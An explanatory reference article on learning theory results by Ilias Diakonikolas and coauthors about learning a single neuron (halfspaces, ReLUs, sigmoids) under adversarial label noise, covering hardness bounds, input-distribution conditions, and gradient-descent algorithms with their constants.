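# Ilias Diakonikolas and coauthors on learning a single neuron with adversarial label noise

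## The problem and why a constant factor is the goal

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed one-dimensional function, the activation, to the sum. It computes x ↦ σ(w·x), where x is the input vector, w is the weight vector and σ is the activation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation max(0, t), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−t)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the sign function as activation, the neuron outputs +1 when w·x is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Learning theorists call such a neuron a halfspace because its boundary is a flat surface through the origin that divides the input space in two.

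Learning a neuron means finding good weights from examples, each with an input x and a label y. If some neuron fits every label exactly, the task is tractable, since linear programming finds a consistent halfspace and gradient descent fits many other activations under some assumptions about the inputs. It is harder when no neuron fits all the labels.

Ilias Diakonikolas, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has studied that case for years. He received the 2024 Grace Murray Hopper Award for his work on robust statistics (ACM, 2025). He wrote the two central papers with Vasilis Kontonis, Christos Tzamos and Nikos Zarifis, and Puqian Wang and Jelena Diakonikolas joined for later papers.

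### Labels that no neuron fits

In this setting, the inputs come from a reasonable distribution, but the labels may be anything. This is called adversarial label noise, as though an opponent had rewritten labels to do the most harm, or agnostic learning, because the learner assumes nothing about where the labels came from. The learner is therefore compared with the best available neuron. The smallest error that any neuron with the given activation achieves is opt, and w* is a weight vector that achieves it. For halfspaces, error means the share of examples with the wrong sign. For other activations, it means the squared loss F(w), which is half the average of (σ(w·x) − y)².

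Four examples, each with a single input number, show how opt behaves. A neuron with weight 1 generates the clean labels below, and an adversary then changes the last label.

| Input x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ReLU label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted ReLU label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Clean halfspace label | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Corrupted halfspace label | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

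For the halfspace, any positive weight gets three of the four corrupted labels right, and a negative weight gets one right, so opt is 1/4. For the ReLU, the original weight of 1 now has squared loss 25/8. A weight of 3 misses the third label by 2 and the fourth by 1, for a loss of 5/8. No weight has a lower loss, so opt is 5/8 and w* is 3. By corrupting the labels, the adversary has also changed the best weight. The learner has to compete with this new weight, and it cannot tell from the corrupted data that the original weight was 1.

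An adversary can do more with real-valued labels than with ±1 labels. Flipping a ±1 label always adds the same amount to the error, so a misclassification rate of 1% means that 99% of the labels agree with the best halfspace. A squared loss of 0.005 doesn't guarantee that any label is clean. The adversary can cause that loss by shifting every label by 0.1, or by shifting one label in 10,000 by 10. The second attack is especially troublesome for gradient descent, because each example moves the weights in proportion to how far its label is from the prediction.

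### What the learner must achieve

A constant-factor approximation guarantees error at most C·opt + ε, where ε is an extra error that the user picks and C depends on neither the dimension d nor ε. The running time should be polynomial in d and 1/ε. In the ReLU example, a learner with C = 2 and negligible ε may return any weight between 2 and 4.

Requiring the factor to be independent of the dimension d rules out some earlier guarantees. *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of gradient descent for ReLUs that guaranteed only an error of order d·opt. When d is 1,000, that bound is of little use unless opt is far below 1/1000. Even a constant-factor guarantee is informative only when the noise is fairly low. For halfspaces, a coin flip meets the guarantee once C·opt exceeds 1/2.

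A learner is proper if its output must be a neuron with the given activation. An improper learner may return any function that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as a polynomial or a large network. The algorithms in the two central papers are proper, which makes these positive results stronger. An impossibility result, however, is stronger if it also rules out improper learners.

Two families of hardness results explain why the target has this form. The first suggests that achieving C = 1 requires too much computation even for very well-behaved inputs. The second rules out every constant C when the inputs may be arbitrary.

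### The price of matching the best neuron

Suppose the inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, one of the most favorable assumptions, and the learner must reach opt + ε. For halfspaces, the standard method is polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels by minimizing the average absolute difference, then thresholds the result to get signs. A polynomial of degree k in d variables has roughly d^k coefficients, and approximating a halfspace to within ε takes degree of order 1/ε², so the running time is d^O(1/ε²). Ignoring the hidden constant, d = 100 and ε = 0.1 give 100^100, or 10^200, steps.

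Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) gave strong evidence that no much faster algorithm exists by proving a statistical query (SQ) lower bound in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*. Instead of seeing individual examples, an SQ algorithm requests averages, over the whole distribution, of functions of (x, y) with values between −1 and 1. Each answer is correct up to a chosen tolerance. Most known learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, since a gradient is an average. An SQ lower bound proves that every such algorithm needs either a huge number of queries or extremely accurate answers, which take a huge number of samples to obtain.

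The proof uses labels that depend on the input only along one hidden direction. For each k there is a function f of one variable, with values ±1 and at most k + 1 constant pieces, such that the average of f(z)·z^t over a Gaussian z is zero for every power t below k. Each input x gets the label f(v·x), where v is a random direction. Queries of ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish these labels from coin flips, because all the low-order averages agree. Yet f has few pieces, so some halfspace beats guessing by an amount of order 1/k. A learner that reaches opt + ε, with ε slightly smaller than that advantage, could distinguish the labels from coin flips, so its complexity must be about d^Ω(1/ε).

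In *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) raised the exponent in the lower bound for halfspaces to 1/ε², which matches polynomial regression. For ReLUs they proved a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for root-mean-square error. For sigmoids, the general SQ lower bound is only d^Ω(log(1/ε)), and polynomials of degree about log²(1/ε) approximate a sigmoid well. The sigmoid bound still grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the often-quoted d^poly(1/ε) barrier applies to halfspaces and ReLUs, not sigmoids.

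An SQ bound does not cover algorithms outside the SQ class, which occasionally succeed where SQ algorithms fail. For example, Gaussian elimination, which works on individual examples, finds a hidden parity in noiseless data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, closed most of this gap with a reduction from Learning with Errors (LWE). LWE is the cryptographic problem of distinguishing many linear equations in a secret vector, taken modulo a number q and with small random errors, from equations with random right-hand sides. The reduction turns LWE samples into Gaussian inputs whose labels alternate between +1 and −1 in thin parallel stripes. Assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time, no efficient algorithm of any kind can distinguish these labels from coin flips. A suitable halfspace still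 predicts them slightly better than chance, so a learner that efficiently reached opt + ε would break LWE. The resulting lower bounds on running time are again of the form d^poly(1/ε) for halfspaces and ReLUs, once ε is below a small power of 1/log d.

These constructions also show why a constant-factor guarantee avoids the barrier. In the hard halfspace instances, opt is just under 1/2, so a guarantee of 2·opt is trivial. When opt is small, the best halfspace leaves a strong signal that polynomial-time algorithms can find. The constant can even be close to 1. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis point out that known approximation schemes for both halfspaces and ReLUs reach (1 + γ)·opt + ε for any γ > 0, with an exponent on d that grows polynomially in 1/γ.

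Work in 2026 has strengthened the evidence for this boundary without moving it. The 2023 reduction did not cover halfspaces through the origin, because it compared two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which misses the origin. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that under the same kind of LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces through the origin gets within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of opt, for any c > 0. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, improved the analysis of polynomial regression for several richer classes, but the exponent for halfspaces stayed at 1/ε².

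Relaxing the goal slightly does not help much either. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2026) require the learner to compete only with halfspaces whose inputs are perturbed by small Gaussian noise of size r. When r is at least ε, the SQ complexity is still d^Ω(1/r² + log(1/ε)).

### Why the inputs need structure

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* that, without an assumption on the input distribution, no polynomial-time learner, even an improper one, achieves C·opt + ε for any constant C. The result holds for every nonconstant activation that levels off to a finite value on at least one side, including ReLUs and sigmoids. Earlier NP-hardness results had excluded only proper learners. Some condition on the activation is necessary, since with the identity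 function the problem is ordinary least squares.

The theorem has two versions, an unconditional SQ lower bound and one that covers all algorithms but relies on an assumption about random XOR formulas. Given n variables with values ±1, a K-XOR clause specifies the sign of the product of K of them, some possibly negated. The task is to distinguish a list in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the clauses from a list of random clauses with random signs. The assumption is that there are constants b > 0 and η between 0 and 1/2 such that, for every sufficiently large K, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with about n^(b√K·log K) clauses. The best known efficient algorithm needs about n^(K/2) clauses, which is far more when K is large. The noise η is essential because Gaussian elimination solves the problem without it.

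The step from formulas to neurons uses the fact that a product of K signs depends only on their sum, which for random signs is rarely much further than √K from zero. A polynomial of fairly low degree can reproduce the product on that range and push the activation to its flat end outside it. A polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so if the learner receives the monomials as inputs, the polynomial and activation together form a single neuron. Taking majorities over groups of clauses can then make the noise arbitrarily small. Either some neuron fits almost perfectly, or the labels are coin flips and every hypothesis has an error above a fixed constant.

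Here, unlike in the Gaussian constructions, opt is close to zero in the structured case. A learner with any constant factor C would have to find the structure, so this barrier is much more restrictive. It still stood in June 2026, when *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) cited both barriers as the reason for aiming at O(opt) + ε. The paper keeps that target even though its learner may choose the points whose labels it sees.

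### Well-behaved distributions

The remaining option is to make an assumption about the inputs, preferably a weaker one than that they are Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues place conditions only on projections of the input onto one or two dimensions. This is enough because the learner's vector w and the target w* span at most a plane, and the two neurons' outputs depend only on the input's projection onto that plane. The conditions involve two positive constants, L and R.

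The distribution must first have mean zero and identity covariance, so its spread is the same in every direction. This excludes data far to one side of the origin, where a halfspace through the origin would give almost every point the same label. It also excludes data that hardly vary in some direction, because the weight along that direction would barely affect the labels.

The density of the projection must be at least L at every point whose coordinates are at most R in absolute value. This rules out distributions with no mass near the origin, such as four tight clusters at the corners of a square. With those inputs, one can rotate the boundary of a halfspace a long way through the gaps between clusters without changing any label, so the data cannot determine its direction. With enough density around the origin, two halfspaces at an angle θ always disagree on a share of inputs at least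 proportional to θ.

The last condition caps the density at (1/L)·e^(−L‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Near the origin, the cap keeps the data from concentrating on a few points. It rules out inputs at the corners of a cube, for example, because their projection onto two coordinates lands on only four points. It also ensures that a thin strip along a boundary holds only a small share of the data, which limits how much of the evidence the adversary can spoil by corrupting a few labels there. Far from the origin, the cap makes inputs exponentially rare. Without it, a distant input with a bad label could dominate the squared loss.

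*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) has a looser tail condition, which admits densities that fall off only like 1/(‖x‖ + 1)^(2+s) with s > 2. In misclassification error, a mistake on a distant point counts no more than a mistake on a nearby one.

The standard Gaussian meets all of these conditions. Its projection onto any plane has density e^(−‖x‖²/2)/(2π), which is about 0.16 at the origin and never below 0.058 on the square where both coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, so L = 0.05 and R = 1 work in every dimension. Two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on exactly a fraction θ/π of Gaussian inputs, or 10% at 18 degrees. The same conditions hold, with other constants, for every log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with mean zero and identity covariance, such as the uniform distribution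 on a suitably scaled cube. The conditions fail for the inputs in the XOR construction, whose coordinates take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

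## Learning halfspaces with a smoothed step loss

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the misclassification rate of a halfspace. The loss on each example is 0 if the halfspace labels it correctly and 1 if not, so turning the boundary slightly leaves the loss on almost every example unchanged, and the gradient is zero. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas and colleagues replace this step function with a sigmoid and prove that gradient descent on the resulting loss gives a constant-factor approximation when the inputs are well-behaved.

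### The loss and the algorithm

The loss averages S(−y w·x/‖w‖) over all examples, where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/h)). Here w·x/‖w‖ is the signed distance from the input to the boundary, and multiplying it by −y makes it positive when the halfspace misclassifies the input. The smoothing width h sets how gradual the step is. With h = 0.1, S is 0.5 for a point on the boundary, about 0.95 for a point 0.3 away on the wrong side, and about 0.05 for a point 0.3 away on the right side. The loss is not convex, because S levels off near 1 for badly misclassified points.

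The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on the unit sphere. At each step it draws a fresh example, moves w against the gradient of that example's loss and rescales w to length 1. Rescaling does not change the halfspace, and it keeps w away from the origin, where the gradient of the normalized loss changes too abruptly. After about d/h⁴ steps, with high probability, at least one of the vectors visited has a small gradient. That vector may not be the last one, so the algorithm keeps them all as candidates.

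The right h is proportional to opt, which the learner does not know, so the algorithm does a binary search over a grid of values spaced ε apart. This takes about log(1/ε) runs. The algorithm then tests all the candidates on about log(d/ε)/ε² fresh examples and returns the one with the fewest mistakes. The theorem guarantees error O(opt) + ε with high probability from d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

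Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, had already reached this error for log-concave inputs, but with an algorithm that takes about log(1/ε) rounds. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the examples in a band around the current boundary and minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x/τ), over weight vectors close to the current one. It then shrinks the band, the scale τ and the search radius by a constant factor. The remaining candidates make few mistakes outside the band, so progress depends on the examples inside it. A band of width b holds a share of the inputs proportional to b, so the noise rate inside it is at most of order opt/b, which stays small until b gets close to opt.

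The smoothed step has a similar effect without separate rounds, because its slope is steep only near the boundary and decays exponentially beyond a distance of about h. However, it needs more labels. If the learner can choose which inputs to have labeled, the number of labels grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε for the method of Awasthi and colleagues, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the smoothed loss.

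### Why a small gradient is enough

The key lemma shows that every point with a small gradient is close to w* or −w*, so there is no need to find the global minimum of the non-convex loss, which is hard in general. The proof uses the plane spanned by w and w*. Let x₂ be the signed distance of an input from the current boundary, x₁ its position along that boundary, and θ the angle between w and w*. The loss does not depend on the length of w, so the gradient can only rotate w. Each example contributes y·x₁·S′(x₂) to the rotation, up to sign, where S′ is the slope of S. This slope is of order 1/h in a band of width about h around the boundary and tiny elsewhere.

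The boundary of w* crosses the band near its middle, so the clean labels are mostly +1 on one half and −1 on the other. Since x₁ also changes sign there, nearly all the clean points in the band turn w toward w*. The exceptions lie between the boundary of w* and the line through the origin along w, where |x₁| is at most |x₂/tan θ|. The band holds a share of order h of the inputs, each with weight 1/h, so the total contribution does not shrink as h does.

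Diakonikolas and colleagues make this precise with two constants, R and U. The density of the projected inputs is at least 1/U within distance R of the origin and at most U everywhere. The clean points then contribute at least R²/(16U) − 2U·h²/sin²θ. The subtracted term comes from the exceptions and is small once θ is a large enough multiple of h.

The adversary chooses which inputs are noisy, and these make up a fraction opt of all inputs. The proof bounds their effect with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. One factor is 1 on noisy points and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is opt. The other is x₁·S′(x₂), whose average square is of order 1/h because it has size 1/h on a fraction h of the inputs. The noisy points therefore contribute at most √(2U·opt/h). The proof doubles this bound because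 a flipped label removes a helpful contribution and adds a harmful one.

If opt is a small enough fraction of h, the clean points contribute more to the gradient than the noisy ones whenever the angle between w and w* is not within O(h) of 0 or π, and the gradient's norm is then at least R²/(64U). Any vector with a smaller gradient therefore lies within an angle O(h) of w* or −w*. If it is near w*, its halfspace disagrees with the best one on an O(h) fraction of the inputs, so its error is at most opt + O(h). Setting h proportional to opt makes this error O(opt).

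The lemma cannot exclude −w*, because the gradient is also small near the worst halfspace. The algorithm therefore adds −w to the candidates for every w that gradient descent visits. When opt is small, a vector near −w* gets almost every label wrong, so the final test selects its opposite instead. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, also keeps both signs in a short new proof of the lemma and uses the lemma as a step toward halfspaces with a threshold.

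### Why the step must not be too sharp

*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the loss for an easier kind of noise. Under Massart noise, the adversary chooses a flipping probability for each input, up to a bound η below 1/2. Labels are still more likely right than wrong at every point, so the noise can weaken the clean signal in the band, to no less than 1 − 2η of its strength, but cannot reverse it. Any sufficiently small h works, and a smaller h brings the stationary points closer to w*, so the learner can get arbitrarily close to w*.

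Adversarial noise has no such limit at individual points. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, opt is 0.01 and the learner sets h = 0.001. The strip within 0.01 of any boundary through the origin holds about 0.8% of the inputs, and nearly all of the weight S′ falls inside it. The adversary can pick a halfspace far from w* and flip half the labels in its strip at random, which changes only 0.4% of all labels. The strip then contains no information about w*, so the gradient nearly vanishes and gradient descent can stop at that halfspace. With h = 0.1, the strip extends to a distance of 1 and holds about 68% of the inputs, so the same attack would require flipping about 34% of all labels. A larger h protects better against such attacks, but the lemma's guarantee on w* is then less precise, so h has to match the noise level.

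The argument also relies on the density conditions, so it does not cover inputs on the hypercube (the corners of a cube). Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first fully polynomial-time algorithm for uniform inputs on the hypercube, but its error is O(opt^(1/25)) + ε. Even ignoring the hidden constant, this bound is better than random guessing only when opt is below about 3 in 100 million.

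### Why a convex loss falls short

Logistic regression and support vector machines minimize convex losses, for which gradient descent can find the global minimum. For halfspaces, such a loss has the form ℓ(−y w·x), where ℓ is convex and never decreases. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no loss of this form guarantees O(opt), even with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. Moreover, a single noisy distribution defeats every such loss at once. (For ReLUs, by contrast, a convex surrogate does achieve a constant factor.)

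The adversary picks a radius Z beyond which about an opt fraction of the inputs lie, and flips labels beyond it in sectors chosen so that the distant points all push w to rotate in the same direction. The push from each point is proportional to its distance times the slope of ℓ. Since ℓ is convex, its slope never falls as a point becomes more badly misclassified, so the distant points together push with strength of order opt·Z. When w is at a small angle θ from w*, the clean points push back with strength only of order θ, so the two can balance only when θ is at least of order opt·Z. With the smoothed step, the slope at distance r is at most e^(−r/h)/h, so these distant labels have almost no influence.

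The damage therefore depends on how far the tail of the inputs extends. The radius Z is of order √log(1/opt) for Gaussian inputs and log(1/opt) for log-concave inputs with exponential tails. For heavy-tailed inputs, whose density falls like 1/‖x‖^(2+s), it is of order opt^(−1/s). The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the error, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Inputs | Error of any convex loss, at least of order | opt = 0.01 | opt = 0.000001 |
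|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | 0.021 | 0.0000037 |
| Log-concave | opt·log(1/opt) | 0.046 | 0.000014 |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | opt^(1−1/s) | 0.046 | 0.0001 |

The missing constants matter at realistic noise levels. At opt = 0.01, the constants in the proof give a Gaussian lower bound of less than 0.1% on the share of inputs where the convex minimizer disagrees with w* (this reference's own calculation). That is too small to show that the minimizer's error exceeds opt. The theorem establishes that the ratio of error to opt grows without limit as opt shrinks, but not that convex losses do badly at 1% noise.

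The worst case is more severe for logistic regression. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) proves that gradient descent on convex losses reaches error of about √opt + ε for a broad class of inputs. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (2022), Ji, Ahn and colleagues constructed a well-behaved distribution on which the logistic minimizer has error of at least order √opt. Their explicit lower bound is √opt/(60π), which exceeds opt once opt is below about 0.00003. The construction relies on abrupt jumps in the density, and logistic regression gets within a logarithmic factor of opt when the density varies smoothly with direction and has light tails.

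Ji and colleagues also showed that adding a second convex step nearly closes the gap without the smoothness condition. Their algorithm runs logistic regression, then starts from that solution and minimizes a hinge loss over a restricted set of vectors. For well-behaved inputs with light tails, this gives error O(opt·log(1/opt)) + ε from about d/ε² examples, while the smoothed loss needs about d/ε⁴. Localization also solves only convex problems, and it reaches O(opt). The lower bound therefore applies to minimizing one convex loss over the whole distribution, but not to using convex optimization in several steps.

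### How practical the guarantee is

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe their algorithm as simple and practical, but the paper reports no experiments. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for an experiment. Another rejected the claim that localization is impractical, because it needs only about log(1/ε) rounds and solves each convex problem to constant accuracy. A third doubted that the new method is simpler, because it has to search over opt. In their response, published by NeurIPS, Diakonikolas and colleagues said that a reasonable upper bound on opt is typically known in advance, and that the algorithm is then plain stochastic gradient descent.

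The search is a small burden compared with the number of examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, d/ε⁴ is 10 billion, before constants and logarithmic factors.

The constants in the lemma are a bigger problem. The lemma requires opt ≤ R⁴h/(2¹⁵U³), and the paper does not evaluate this condition for any distribution. The following calculation for the standard Gaussian with R = 1 is this reference's own. The lowest density within distance 1 of the origin is e^(−1/2)/(2π), so U = 2π√e, or about 10.4, and the condition becomes opt ≤ h/36,000,000.

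A large h does not help, because the lemma only excludes directions more than 4√2·πU·h/R from both w* and −w*, which is about 184h radians here. Once h reaches 0.0085, this angle is π/2 and the lemma excludes nothing. The proved bound is therefore informative only if opt is below about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one wrong label in four billion. At higher noise levels the theorem is still true, but only because the constant hidden in O(opt) is about two billion. Choosing a different R improves the threshold by less than 10%.

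This constant is so large mostly because the same crude estimates have to cover every well-behaved distribution. For the Gaussian, the clean contribution is exactly 1/π times the average of e^(−h²u²/(2 sin²θ)), where u follows the standard logistic distribution. Cauchy–Schwarz limits the effect of the noise to about 0.52·√(opt/h), including the factor of two. With h = 6·opt and opt at most a few percent, the clean contribution exceeds this bound at every angle more than about 9·opt radians from both w* and −w*. A stationary point on the correct side then has error of at most about 4·opt, or 4% when opt is 1%. This calculation, which is also the reference's own, assumes exact gradients and a well-chosen h, so it doesn't estimate the number of examples needed. It shows that the method can tolerate far more noise on Gaussian inputs than the published constants suggest.

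## Gradient descent on the squared loss for sigmoids and ReLUs

Sigmoids and ReLUs, unlike the sign function, have slopes that gradient descent can use, so it can work directly on the squared loss F(w) instead of a smoothed substitute. But F is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a stationary point with much higher loss than w*.

In *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when the inputs are well-behaved, the learner can prevent this by starting at w = 0 for ReLUs and by adding a small penalty on the length of w for sigmoids. The result for the logistic sigmoid was the first polynomial-time constant-factor approximation, even for Gaussian inputs, and it answered a question that a 2020 paper on ReLU regression had left open.

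### Splitting the gradient

A small step against the gradient brings w closer to w* whenever ∇F(w)·(w − w*) is positive. For the squared loss, this quantity is the average over all examples of

(σ(w·x) − y) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − w*·x),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. The proof writes the first factor as (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) + (σ(w*·x) − y), which splits the average into a clean part and a noise part.

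The clean part is what remains if every label equals σ(w*·x). Since the activation never decreases, its slope is never negative, and σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x) and w·x − w*·x cannot have opposite signs, so every example contributes zero or more to the clean part. This argument requires the activation to be monotone but doesn't require the loss to be convex.

The noise part contains the factor σ(w*·x) − y, whose average square is 2·opt by the definition of opt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise part is at most √(2·opt) times the root mean square of σ′(w·x)·(w − w*)·x, whichever labels the adversary changes. If σ has slope at most 1 and the inputs have identity covariance, this bound is at most √(2·opt)·‖w − w*‖.

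The theorem for ReLUs covers any monotone activation whose slope is bounded everywhere and stays above a positive constant for t ≥ 0. When w·x and w*·x are both positive, the two ReLUs differ by exactly (w − w*)·x, so each such input x adds ((w − w*)·x)² to the clean part. Unless w and w* point in nearly opposite directions, a well-behaved distribution has enough of these inputs, spread in every direction, to make the clean part at least a constant times ‖w − w*‖².

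The clean part thus grows with the square of the distance, while the noise part grows only linearly, so they can cancel only when ‖w − w*‖ is O(√opt). At that distance, the outputs of the two neurons differ by O(opt) in mean square, so F(w) is O(opt).

### The constant for Gaussian inputs

The calculation is short when the inputs are Gaussian, w* has length 1 and w is a positive multiple of w* at distance r from it. Both ReLUs are then active on the same half of the inputs. The clean part is r²/2, and the noise part is at most √(2·opt)·r/√2 = r√opt. At a stationary point they must cancel, so r is at most 2√opt. The root-mean-square difference between the two neurons is r/√2, and the triangle inequality gives

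F(w) ≤ ½·(r/√2 + √(2·opt))² ≤ 4·opt.

With opt = 0.01, r is at most 0.2 and the loss at most 0.04. (The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own.)

These bounds are loose on the ray, where F is a quadratic function of the length of w and w* is its only minimum. The same method works off the ray for Gaussian inputs and any w within 90 degrees of w*, where the clean part is at least 0.22·r² and the noise part is still at most r√opt. Every stationary point in that region therefore has r below 4.6√opt and a loss of at most 11·opt.

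As with halfspaces, the constants in the general proof are far larger. For a Gaussian, with R = 1 and L ≈ 0.0585, they bound r by about 312√opt and the loss by about 100,000·opt. When w* has length 1, the neuron with w = 0 has a loss of about 1/4, so this guarantee improves on it only if opt is below about 0.0000025.

### Why the ReLU algorithm starts at zero

When w points away from w*, few inputs activate both neurons, and the clean part of the gradient can be too weak to overcome the noise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and w* has length 1. The adversary keeps the labels where w*·x is positive and changes them from 0 to 2√opt·|w*·x| elsewhere, so w* has loss exactly opt. The neuron with weight vector −2√opt·w* fits the altered labels perfectly and outputs 0 on the other half of the inputs. This vector is a local minimum with loss 1/4, however small opt is.

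Gradient descent from 0 avoids this trap. It starts at distance ‖w*‖ from w*, and every vector closer than that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with w*. The clean part is strong throughout this region, so with a suitably small step size, each step keeps w in the region and reduces its distance from w* until that distance is O(√opt). If ‖w*‖ is itself O(√opt), no steps are needed, because w = 0 already has loss O(opt).

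When gradient descent starts at w = 0, its first step depends on the value chosen for the ReLU's derivative at 0, because every input lies at the corner where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. If that value is 1, the gradient is minus the average of y·x. For Gaussian inputs with clean labels, this equals −w*/2, so the first step points directly toward w*. If the value is 0, the gradient is zero and gradient descent stays at w = 0.

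Diakonikolas and colleagues implicitly take the ReLU's derivative at 0 to be 1, because their condition on the slope includes t = 0. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) do so explicitly in an earlier analysis, *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, and describe this choice as consistent with modern software. However, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) report in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. Anyone running the algorithm in these libraries would have to compute the first step separately or start somewhere other than 0. Frei and colleagues note that a small random Gaussian start is closer to w* than 0 is with probability approaching 1/2, which is enough for their proof.

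### How a sigmoid can get stuck

Sigmoids pose a different problem because they are nearly flat away from zero. An example on a flat part has almost no effect on the gradient, even if the neuron's prediction is completely wrong. The longer w is, the more examples lie on the flat parts. With the logistic sigmoid and a weight vector of length 1,000, the slope at an input only 0.02 from the boundary w·x = 0 is about e^(−20), or two billionths.

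Diakonikolas and colleagues show that adversarial label noise can create bad local minima even with Gaussian inputs. Their counterexample uses the ramp activation, which equals t between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. For any opt, however small, they construct labels for which F has a local minimum with loss at least 1/2.

A version worked out for this reference shows the mechanism. Let w* be 1,000 times a unit vector v, so that its neuron outputs the sign of v·x except within 0.001 of the boundary v·x = 0. The adversary changes only the labels of inputs within 0.002 of the boundary, replacing them with the outputs of the opposite neuron, −w*. This strip contains 0.16% of the inputs, and F(w*) is about 0.002.

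At −w*, the ramp has a nonzero slope only within 0.001 of the boundary, and the neuron fits the altered labels there perfectly, so the gradient is zero. A slight change to the weights worsens this fit and brings almost no unaltered examples into the sloped region, so −w* is a local minimum. Yet the neuron at −w* gives the wrong sign on 99.8% of the inputs, and its loss is almost 2, the largest possible value for labels and outputs between −1 and 1.

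The halfspace loss has the same weakness when its step is too sharp. A sigmoid neuron is a smoothed step with a width of about 1/‖w‖. For halfspaces the learner fixes the smoothing width h, but with a sigmoid, gradient descent can narrow the step by making w longer.

### How a penalty removes the bad minima

The proof must measure the gradient in a way that accounts for this flattening. Suppose w is long and points in a direction far from that of w*. Only inputs within about 1/‖w‖ of the boundary contribute much to the gradient, and they are a fraction of order 1/‖w‖ of all inputs. Their positions vary by about 1 along the boundary but by at most order 1/‖w‖ perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore shrinks at different rates in different directions as ‖w‖ grows, as the table shows (constants omitted).

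| Component of the gradient | Size with clean labels | Largest effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to w | up to 1/‖w‖ | √opt/‖w‖^(1/2) |
| Along w | 1/‖w‖² | √opt/‖w‖^(3/2) |

An ordinary gradient norm would make a long, bad w look nearly stationary. The paper instead uses a weighted norm that multiplies the component perpendicular to w by ‖w‖^(1/2) and the component along w by ‖w‖^(3/2). After this weighting, the noise contributes at most order √opt for any w, while the clean labels contribute about 1/√‖w‖. The clean labels dominate as long as ‖w‖ is below a small constant times 1/opt, so any bad stationary point must be at least about that long.

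The learner can discourage such long vectors by minimizing F(w) + (ρ/2)‖w‖² instead of F(w). The penalty adds ρw to the gradient, so each step pulls w toward the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues set ρ to a constant times opt³. When w has length 1/opt, the penalty's contribution to the gradient is of order opt³/opt = opt². The noise contributes at most order √opt·opt^(3/2) = opt² along w. With a large enough constant in ρ, the penalty therefore outweighs the noise before the clean labels' contribution becomes too small to do so. For longer vectors, the penalty's contribution grows while the noise's shrinks.

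The penalty must not rule out good solutions either. The best sigmoid may have a very long weight vector, for example when the labels come from a halfspace. Shortening that vector to length 1/opt changes the outputs noticeably only within a distance of about opt from the boundary, so it adds O(opt) to the loss. The penalty for the shortened vector is of order opt³/opt² = opt, so the penalized problem still has a solution with total loss O(opt). The proof shows that every point where the weighted gradient is small enough has F(w) = O(opt).

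### The two algorithms

For sigmoids, the learner runs gradient descent on the penalized loss and can start at 0. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/opt. Since a sigmoid's outputs are bounded, the learner can first clip the labels to the same range, which never moves a label farther from any neuron's output. Choosing ρ requires an estimate of opt, which the learner can search for as it does when setting the smoothing width for halfspaces.

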